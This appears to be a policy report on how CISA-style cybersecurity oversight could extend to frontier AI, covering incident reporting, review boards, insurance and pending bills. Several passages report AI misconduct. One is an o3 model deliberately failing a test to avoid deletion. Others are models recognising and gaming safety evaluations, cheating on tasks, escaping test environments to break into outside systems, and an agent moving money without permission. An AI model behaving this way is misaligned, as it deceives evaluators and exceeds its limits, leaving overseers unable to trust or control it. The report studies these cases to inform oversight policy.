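CISA's catalog lists only software flaws that have a clear remedy, but flaws in AI models are hard to remedy. If criminals find a prompt that gets a model to write ransomware, the developer can block it, and a slightly reworded version may still work the next day.

The catalog is also useful because thousands of organizations run their own copies of the same software, and each has to install the update. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix a weakness for all its customers at once. The customers would have little to do, so publishing the weakness before fixing it would mainly help attackers. A public list makes more sense for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix other people's copies.

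A public database called ATLAS, from the nonprofit MITRE, already describes ways to attack AI systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes also cataloging ways to use AI to attack other things, based on real cases and on what research suggests is possible. Such a catalog would give incident reports a shared vocabulary, making them easier to compare. Mascellino reports that CISA's incident form now includes details from ATT&CK, MITRE's equivalent database for ordinary hacking.

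Ee and colleagues think the owners of such a database should strongly consider limiting public access, since it could teach criminals new methods. But this would lose a major advantage of CISA's catalog, which even a utility with no security budget can read for free. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the defenses and show the attack methods only to vetted readers.

They also want CISA to assess how frontier AI affects the ten most vulnerable "national critical functions," a category that includes supplying water and distributing electricity. CISA would repeat the assessment at least every one to two years. That interval looks too long now, since Anthropic went from its first Mythos model to Mythos 5 in about two months.

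### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's power over federal agencies would need the least change. If an AI agent started copying an agency's files to an outside server, CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect it, as it did with SolarWinds software in 2020. It could also order them to limit what their agents can reach and log what the agents do. CISA could probably issue these orders under existing law, because the agents would be running on systems it already protects. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers proposed further safeguards for federal AI agents in November.

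Such orders might indirectly improve the products that developers sell to everyone, because developers want the government's business. But the orders could not change how a developer runs its own tests.

### Early warning of dangerous abilities

A 2024 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would tell the government about a model's dangerous abilities before anyone misused them. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* adapts the practice of reporting software flaws privately, so that defenders can act before attackers learn of them. Its main example works like this:

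1. A developer finds that its new model can discover and exploit software flaws without human help.
2. The developer tells a coordinator, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.
3. The coordinator passes the report to the agency responsible for that kind of danger. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, this is CISA.
4. CISA verifies the finding and arranges for infrastructure owners to use the model to find flaws in their own systems and fix them.

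Reporting would be mandatory for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which FAS expected to affect only a few companies. The coordinator would initially need $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Even 1,000 reports a year would be fewer than three a day, a small fraction of what CISA expects under CIRCIA, so the coordinator should have time to read them properly.

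Events in 2026 followed the example quite closely. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos with no reporting law in place, but CISA got full access only in June, without clear instructions. The government had the warning but had not decided in advance who would act on it, which was the other half of the FAS plan.

The export control bureau looks like a worse choice of coordinator than it did in 2024. FAS chose the bureau partly because Executive Order 14110 already directed developers' reports there, and President Trump has since revoked that order. Commerce then used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline, which gives developers a reason not to tell the department about a dangerous model.

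FAS also considered the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and thought companies might worry less about it because it does not regulate. CISA was another candidate, partly because DHS could let its advisory groups meet in private. DHS ended the main framework for those private meetings in March 2025.

### Reporting incidents

The early-warning scheme covers what a model could do, so the government would also need reports of actual incidents. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes rules in three phases, based on those for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

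- **Before release**, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose national security risks. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case.
- **After an incident**, the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency coordinates emergency containment if needed.
- **Afterwards**, the agency investigates the cause, with access to documents and some of the model's inner workings. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

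Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help someone without cybersecurity training break into a realistic network. If a user with no such training does it in a classroom exercise, the developer has to report it, even though nobody was harmed. This is a much better trigger for reporting than the catastrophic thresholds in state laws.

But the developer writes the case, and if it is vague, few events would count as incidents. Firms have similar freedom under the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, where they set their own targets. The government would need to review each case and reject claims that no evidence could weaken. Ortega's scheme covers only models that are already public, so it would also have missed the break-ins during tests in 2026. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases that cover internal use too, and a new law should probably require this.

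The 24-hour notice is a stricter version of CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline. The third phase would also create a regulator with the power to make every company fix a weakness found at one of them. CISA has no such power, and CIRCIA mostly requires companies to report incidents.

A reporting deadline would have helped in at least one recent case. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company didn't notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox, according to Johnson. Even if OpenAI learned of the break-in on August 31, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by September 1. But that report would have gone to an American agency, so the rule would also need to specify who notifies foreign victims.

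A reporting deadline can't help with incidents that nobody detects. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A reporting law that doesn't also require developers to monitor their tests could even reward them for not looking for incidents.

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues for tying reporting rules to their policy purposes. After an AI incident, victims need a short warning within hours, but finding out why a model left its test environment may take months. A sensible rule could require the warning first and the explanation later.

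### Power to demand information

CISA's subpoena power is too narrow to be much use in investigating AI incidents. CISA can use it to get a customer's name from an internet provider, but an investigator would want the instructions the testers gave the model, a log of its actions and access to the model itself. Congress would have to create the power to demand these.

It would also have to make developers keep records, because missing records limited the Cyber Safety Review Board's work on Log4j. The October guidance recommends that developers collect and keep evidence but doesn't require it. The investigating agency would probably also need an AI model to help it read all the records, as Hugging Face's security team did.

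### Legal protection and an ISAC for AI

If hackers tried to steal a model, the developer could probably share the address of the hackers' server with competitors under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. But a developer might also want to warn competitors that its model had learned to deceive testers or could help design a biological virus. The law probably wouldn't cover that warning, because neither discovery is a sign of an attack on a computer system.

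FAS recommends similar protections for reports about dangerous abilities, including exemptions from public records requests and safeguards for employees who speak up. It also suggests protection from antitrust law, which needs more care in AI than in cybersecurity because there are few frontier developers. They could exchange warnings about a hacking method without harming competition, but an agreement to delay their next models might also keep prices high. Congress could protect the warnings but not the agreement, though people who want developers to slow down together might object.

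The Trump administration plans an information-sharing center for AI, or AI-ISAC, which its AI Action Plan assigned to DHS, CAISI and the national cyber director's office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nick Andersen, before he became CISA's acting director, said a draft memo on the center was going through the agencies and that there was no timeline. The plan still seems to be at that stage.

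Developers have a fairly good reason to join an ISAC, because they run similar tests and can make similar mistakes. An ISAC might have brought OpenAI's July warning to Anthropic sooner, but if it had shared the warning confidentially, the public might never have heard about either company's failures. Wong and Saade suggest sharing anonymized incident reports so that others can learn from a failure, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company was involved.

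Andersen said the government wanted to get the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) right so that companies wouldn't feel they needed to create a separate group later. Frontier developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so an AI-ISAC would be most useful if it also passed their warnings on to power companies and hospitals.

CISA has some experience with AI security to build on. In January 2025 it published a playbook for handling AI security incidents with industry, after two practice exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. Andersen also said CISA was working on a replacement for the confidential advisory councils, with groups on particular topics. One of those groups could deal with AI agents.

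### An incident review board

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which would correct several weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board would be established by statute and could subpoena witnesses. Its five members would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. DiMolfetta reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November.

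The president would appoint the members of Markey's board and the Senate would confirm them. Confirmation would make them harder to dismiss casually, but it could also leave the board empty. CISA has gone almost two years without a confirmed director, and the board would need five confirmations.

The board could review hacks by AI agents that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. This scope might not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because a company that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. It also seems to leave out control incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving money without permission.

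The board would not assign legal fault, which should make engineers more willing to talk. Their employers might still worry that victims would use its findings to sue. Congress largely solved this problem in aviation by barring National Transportation Safety Board reports from damages suits, and it could do the same for AI.

### One incident, traced through CISA's present powers

Suppose that on a Monday in early December 2026, an engineer at a frontier developer discovers that a model escaped during a test three weeks earlier. It got into a software company's server, a computer at a city water utility and a website that a contractor runs for the Department of Agriculture. None of the operators of these systems has noticed.

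1. **Telling the government.** The October guidance advises the developer to notify the government, but CISA can't require it. CIRCIA's rule is not yet in force, and it mainly concerns firms that suffer incidents, whereas this developer caused one. State AI laws may not apply either if the break-ins did little harm. *Gap: the company that knows most has no clear duty to report.*
2. **Telling the victims.** If the developer warns the Department of Agriculture, the department must notify CISA even though a contractor runs the website, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. CISA can't make the developer warn the utility or the software company. *Gap: two of the victims may never find out.*
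3. **Identifying the utility.** The developer's records may show only an internet address. If the utility's computer has a security flaw, CISA might be able to subpoena the internet provider for the customer's name. *Gap: CISA needs the address first, and it can't subpoena the developer's records.*
4. **Investigating.** CISA can search the department's own network without permission, but it needs an invitation from the private victims. It can't demand access to the model. The FBI could look for a crime, but the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and the developer may not have intended any of this. The Cyber Safety Review Board has no members. *Gap: nobody has a clear power to find out why the model escaped.*
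5. **Ordering a halt.** CISA could tell civilian agencies to stop using the developer's models, but it can't order the developer to stop the test. Commerce might try export controls again, but these would not obviously prevent Americans from continuing the test inside the company. *Gap: stopping the test depends on the developer.*

If the developer did call CISA voluntarily, the 2015 law would protect some of what it shared, but only until December 11 unless Congress extends the law. The government's response would also be awkward to organize. CISA's (2025) draft national plan divides the work into helping the victim's systems, dealing with the threat, providing intelligence and supporting the affected organization's own response. A cooperative developer whose model carried out the attack doesn't fit neatly into any of these.

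*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have signaled they will investigate AI companies over the summer's hacks and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement might help in some cases, but it would not fill the gaps in CISA's powers.

The AI Kill Switch Act could fill the last one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that DHS could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and one that had not built a kill switch, up to $2 million a day.

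CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covered. In this example, it might treat a three-week-old break-in as an emergency only if the model was still running outside the test. Writing the rules could also take years, as it has for CIRCIA.

| CISA feature | Would it carry over? | What frontier AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Transfers | No new powers, but developers can ignore it |
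| Orders to federal agencies | Transfers | New directives on how agencies use AI agents |
| Free testing | Transfers if changed | A legal right to test models before release, and more money for CAISI |
| Catalog of known dangers | Transfers if changed | Public advice on defenses, with attack methods only for vetted readers |
| Incident reporting | Transfers if changed | A duty on the company whose model caused the incident, including during tests |
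| Legal protection for sharing | Transfers if changed | Protection for findings about a model's abilities and behavior |
| Information-sharing center | Transfers if changed | Confidential meetings, and a route for warnings to reach infrastructure owners |
| Incident review board | Transfers if changed | A basis in law, subpoena power, and authority over incidents that involve no hacking |
| Scanning from outside | Does not transfer | Access to the model itself |
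| Subpoenas to internet providers | Does not transfer | A new power to demand test records and access to models |
| Emergency orders to disconnect | Does not transfer to developers | A new law that lets an agency stop a private company's test or model |

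## Where the comparison between cyber and AI risk fails

Congress designed CISA to help many companies that outsiders often attack. Frontier AI comes from a few companies, which build the source of the danger themselves and haven't yet had a catastrophe to learn from. Some of these differences make an AI overseer's job harder than CISA's, and some make it easier. A few also look smaller given how cybersecurity works in practice.

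### Victims and makers

When ransomware locks up a hospital's records, the hospital and CISA want much the same thing. A frontier developer that finds its own model dangerous has a reason not to tell the government, since doing so could delay a launch. A system that relies on voluntary reporting will probably work less well for AI than for cybersecurity.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists several reasons why developers may take too little care. They are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit. The developer most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the risk most. Suppose five developers could each launch a system with a 3% chance of causing a disaster. They estimate the chance at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each would launch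 only if its estimate were below 2%. The estimates are correct on average, but the developer that estimated 1% launches.

However, cybersecurity involves software makers as well as the victims of attacks. These companies sell flawed products and, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains, disclaim liability in contracts that customers have to accept. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the 20th century. AI developers have copied the software industry. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

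So a frontier developer has more in common with Microsoft than with a water utility. Part of the comparison still holds, but cyber policy did least about software makers, to whom CISA offered a voluntary pledge.

### Five companies instead of 316,000

Frontier AI oversight involves far fewer firms than cybersecurity oversight. CISA expected its incident reporting rule to cover about 316,000 organizations. If each got one inspection every three years, and an inspector could manage 50 a year, the government would need about 2,100 inspectors. Putting 20 full-time inspectors inside each of five frontier developers would take only 100. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because there are so few firms, the law can reach frontier development without a huge increase in the government's capacity.

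A regulator of five companies is easier to capture than a regulator of thousands, meaning that it may come to serve the companies instead of the public. A fine for one utility among thousands rarely becomes a national issue. Holding back one of five frontier developers would affect a fifth of the industry, and its executives can probably get a meeting at the White House. Many of the inspectors would have worked for one of the five, or hope to. Rivals may also try to use the regulator against each other.

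Bank regulators have a similar problem with the inspectors they station inside the largest banks. An AI overseer could move inspectors between developers and publish what they find, but it would have to leave out anything that could teach readers how to misuse a model.

The number of companies that can build a given AI capability may not stay small. Ball estimates that the cost of producing one falls about tenfold each year, so a capability that costs $100 million today might cost $1 million in two years. An overseer that watched only the frontier companies would see each dangerous capability while few companies had it, and would then have a year or two to prepare everyone else.

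### Models that nobody can recall

A software maker that finds a flaw can send its customers an update, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't control other people's copies. Ball notes that anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor how people use it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds that released models cost little to spread, unlike nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex facilities. Any check on a downloadable model therefore has to come before release.

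Many software owners take months to install updates, which weakens the contrast between software and AI. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers doesn't have to wait for others to install a fix. OpenAI, for example, stopped using a new model internally after a series of incidents and rebuilt its safeguards before going further.

The difference depends on how a developer releases its model, and a regulator could reasonably demand more testing of models that people can download. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change. Keeping the weights private helps only as long as nobody steals them.

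### Learning from disasters that haven't happened

Ordinary cyber incidents are common enough for officials and companies to learn from them, but AI catastrophes would hopefully be rare. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Cyber incidents | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance per company per year | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected number | 50 a year | 1 in 40 years |
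| Time needed to collect 50 cases | 1 year | 2,000 years |

If a new rule halved the risk for the 1,000 companies, incidents would fall from about 50 a year to about 25, and officials would probably notice within a year or two. For the five developers, even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the rule had worked. The chance of such a decade would be 78% if each developer's yearly risk were 0.5%, and still 36% if it were 2%. The record therefore could not settle a dispute between a regulator who claimed that the rules had worked and a critic who claimed that they were never needed.

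The usual answer is to study smaller failures. OpenAI turned its model's incidents into new tests, and reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. CSIS wants NIST to run a database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's safety reporting system. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

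Small failures are useful evidence about large ones only if they have the same causes. If a model escapes a test without doing much damage, studying the escape probably reveals a good deal about how a worse one could happen. But studying why a chatbot gave an airline passenger false information reveals very little about whether another model could help someone make a virus.

Experts can also estimate rare risks by modeling how they would come about. Trout's example is nuclear power in the 1970s, when insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years and the government estimated one per 20,000 in its latest report. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. The insurers turned out to be roughly right despite having very little data, which is encouraging. But engineers already knew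 a lot about how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable failure rates for AI behavior.

Catastrophic cyberattacks are also rare. CISA has to plan for a long national blackout caused by hackers, even though it has never had one to learn from. Much of the difference between cyber and AI risk comes from comparing common cyber losses with AI catastrophes.

### Tests that a model may recognize

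An inspector can find out whether a utility has fixed a known flaw by checking which version of the software it runs or by trying the attack. Tests of what an AI model can do are much less conclusive. If a model fails to break into a system, the tester may just have given it poor instructions. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attacking or defending computers, and hacking is probably one of the easier abilities to test.

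The model may also detect that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains how this can spoil both tests of what a model can do and tests of what it tends to do. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model called o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score. When the British AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but revealed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for the previous model.

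Awareness of being tested influences newer models more often. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company said almost nothing about how the awareness had changed the model's behavior, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

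Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in a situation that tempted it to. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The results are tentative, because the experiment took only a couple of days and these figures come from a single situation. On these figures, though, an inspector who told Fable 5.2 about the test would have seen only about a fifth of the cheating.

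*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring had a large effect, which raised or lowered scores depending on whether the description was right or wrong. If tests always made models look too safe, a regulator could allow for that by setting a stricter pass mark, but an error is much harder to correct for when nobody knows its direction.

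Developers are trying to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations with an existing model, removing details that identify the users, and having the new model respond in the old one's place. This seems promising for everyday misbehavior, though it could easily miss an ability that ordinary users never ask for. The method also favors the developer, because outside evaluators generally can't get the conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. A government could send its own testers into the company, where they could use the conversations and study the model's internal activity. O'Brien says evaluators, including CAISI, currently have too little time and access to test models rigorously.

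Cybersecurity assessments can mislead, since companies have suffered major breaches soon after passing them. But an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which ordinary software doesn't usually do. Until tests improve, overseers should treat a good result as one piece of evidence, and they will need to keep monitoring a model after release.

### Rules that go out of date

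CISA has spent more than four years on an incident-reporting rule, while a frontier developer may release several new models in one year. Ball notes that companies also adjust existing models almost weekly. Some early legal thresholds for what counts as a frontier model failed to cover "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. These thresholds will also gradually cover smaller companies that may not be able to comply. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, so that the rules also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

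*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests another way to cope with the pace. Regulators would begin with broad principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, and closely supervise how developers apply them. They would add specific rules, such as a set procedure for testing for dangerous abilities, as experts learned what worked. This approach would let a developer adopt a better test without waiting for officials to rewrite a regulation.

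But broad principles are expensive to enforce and leave companies less sure of what they have to do, so a developer told only to be safe would have good reason to complain. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty, which seems fair given their size. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, but judging practices still takes skilled staff, so Schuett and colleagues want governments to start hiring urgently.

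In 2003, officials also argued against cybersecurity rules on the grounds that technology changed too fast, and that argument held up poorly. Some precautions stay useful for years, and a rule requiring developers to record what a model does during tests would probably still be sensible after ten new generations of models. The pace of AI is a good argument against writing this year's test into law, but less so against having any law.

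### Who has the experts and the computers

An independent researcher can buy a copy of an office program and use a laptop to look for flaws in it. Much of what the public knows about insecure software comes from people who don't work for the company that made it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) acknowledges that almost all the relevant expertise in frontier AI is in the industry. The computing power is mostly there too, so an outsider who doubts a developer's claim about how training affects a model usually can't repeat the training to check.

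Frontier AI is a poor fit for drug-style approval, which the White House briefly considered in May 2026. Bailey points out that drug regulators deal with stable products that experts understand well. An AI overseer would often have to ask the company it regulates to explain its product.

A government can close some of the gap by hiring. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies could also lend engineers to an oversight body, as nuclear operators have done, which would bring in knowledge quickly but make capture more likely. The overseer needs enough expertise to notice when a developer's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, and the legal power to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't need to be able to build a frontier model.

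### What cyber insurance did and didn't do

If officials struggle to write good rules, insurers might do some of the work of regulating AI developers. Courts would make developers pay for the harm they caused, developers would buy insurance, and insurers would charge careless developers more. The government once hoped insurance would improve cybersecurity in a similar way, with insurers collecting data on attacks, learning which precautions worked and offering discounts to companies that took them. In October 2012, between the Senate's two failed votes on security standards, DHS gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance.

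*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the cyber insurance market grew but most of the other expected benefits didn't follow. Many victims never reported attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. They also relied mainly on questionnaires, which might not reveal that a company required a second login check everywhere except on a few old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting prices by revenue and industry. Under that pricing, two hospitals with the same revenue might both pay $200,000 for cover, even if one spent an extra $1 million on security.

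Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to turn out much as cyber insurance did, because there is even less data and the systems are harder to assess. They conclude that only rules set in advance, such as mandatory audits, tests and incident reports, are likely to change much, though they admit that these rules will be extremely hard to write.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks this is too gloomy. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously, and they agree on certain required protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Even crudely priced premiums rise as a company does more business, so they would discourage developers from expanding recklessly. That is a fair point, but a developer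 could then lower its premium only by doing less business, not by doing the same work more safely.

CSIS goes further and calls insurance the only cyber regulator that kept up with the technology. Yet the same paper says the cyber insurance market matured without a good way to verify customers' precautions. Such a method would have let insurers improve their customers' behavior as well as price the risk. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff on the main point.

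In 2026, many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risk at all. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. OpenAI reportedly had coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case. A fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, which are harder for insurers to handle than one large claim.

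Trout proposes a law requiring the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout hopes the developers would form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, which is an insurer that its customers own together. Members would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to watch each other and fund shared safety research. But they would also all want low premiums and lenient standards, which Trout would partly counter by requiring the insurer to have a high credit rating.

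Trout also expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore have to create the demand for this insurance and possibly the supply. Neither side expects insurance to make frontier AI safe without new laws.

No insurance policy would cover the very worst cases. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to prevent an even bigger one. It recommends punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Courts would have to award them after smaller accidents, because little would be left to collect after a catastrophe. A judge would need to estimate how likely the small accident was to have become a disaster, which insurers and regulators also find difficult.

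### Where AI risk is cyber risk

Most of these differences shrink when the danger is that someone will steal a model or use one to hack. In a theft, the developer is a potential victim, like a bank. It needs to limit who can reach the weights, log every access and watch for intruders. An inspector can check all of this without understanding how the model works, so security for model weights looks like a good place to start with specific rules. The standard should be higher than a bank's, though, because a developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels stolen card numbers.

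Much of the old security advice also still applies to AI-enabled hacking. GAO describes an attack in February 2026 in which someone with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, two of the oldest problems in the field. In a more worrying case in June, an attacker used several AI agents to read security research, pick out new techniques and test malicious code against different security products. Defenders can still fix flaws and limit access, but they will probably have less time to do it.

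Hospitals and utilities are also starting to defend themselves with AI, which creates new risks. GAO's options include requiring a person to approve any important action an AI security tool proposes, and keeping a simpler backup in case the tool fails. A water utility might let such a tool block suspicious emails automatically but require an engineer's approval before it disconnected a pump. CISA could give this kind of advice without becoming an expert on frontier models.

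Britain's AI Security Institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. If the institute's testers find that a new model can exploit a common type of software flaw, they can tell the centre, whose job is to warn the owners of affected systems. CAISI and CISA could work together in the same way in the United States. But CISA could help much less if the testers found that a model could help design a biological virus or had learned to deceive them.

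## Late 2026: The competing designs for a federal AI overseer

The three main bills before Congress would all put the overseer of frontier AI in the Commerce Department instead of CISA. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would set up regular evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who would do the testing and whether a developer would need permission before releasing a model.

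None of them is law. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce their bills again.

### The June draft and its $100 million

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger draft. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and in June they released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

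Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a bill that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to write and follow safety plans and report serious incidents to CAISI, which would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. They would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by CAISI, to assess whether those plans reduced catastrophic risk enough. The sponsors argued in a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

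The money would have been nearly seven times CAISI's 2026 funding and slightly more than its British counterpart gets. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it would cover CAISI's expected costs with "a generous margin for error".

The draft also gave CISA some work that suited it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would have extended the 2015 information-sharing law to 2035 and told DHS to plan how to reach small and rural infrastructure owners. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA would have made grants to developers of important open-source software for repairs and security checks, and AI companies would have had to give those developers access to models that find flaws. These measures could have helped software such as Log4j, a free logging tool.

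On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the part on frontier oversight, as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes nine sections, none of which deals with funding or hiring, so the bill dropped the $100 million and the draft's hiring powers. The new regulator would have started with a long list of duties and no promise of staff to carry them out, though a short bill is easier to pass and Congress can fund an office separately.

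### Whom the July bill covered

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below. Its revenue and spending tests cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
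| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

The June draft would have sent verifiers to every large developer, which it defined as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill kept them only for the largest of these developers. The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training but had nothing to sell would stay in the bottom tier, with no safety framework or audit, however dangerous its model was.

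Officials could not easily close gaps like this because the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them. Ball describes a fast fall in AI costs. If part of that fall comes from needing less computation, a model with today's dangerous abilities could soon be trained below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### What the July bill could see and compel

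A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. A "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model, loss of control over one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so the July break-ins would probably have qualified. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the result "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement. According to the post, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days in the June draft.

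The developer in the earlier example, which discovered its model's escape on a Monday, would have to tell the Under Secretary by Thursday. If the developer were very large, its verifier could read the test records immediately. These provisions would fill two of the gaps in CISA's powers. But the sponsors' summary mentions no duty to warn the victims, so the water utility would still depend on the Under Secretary for a warning.

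The bill also did little to prevent the escape. It lists nine subjects for a developer's safety framework, including security for model weights, but none specifically covers keeping a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containment after the Hugging Face break-in.

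The big stick is an emergency order:

1. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary may issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
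3. A final order needs a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order.

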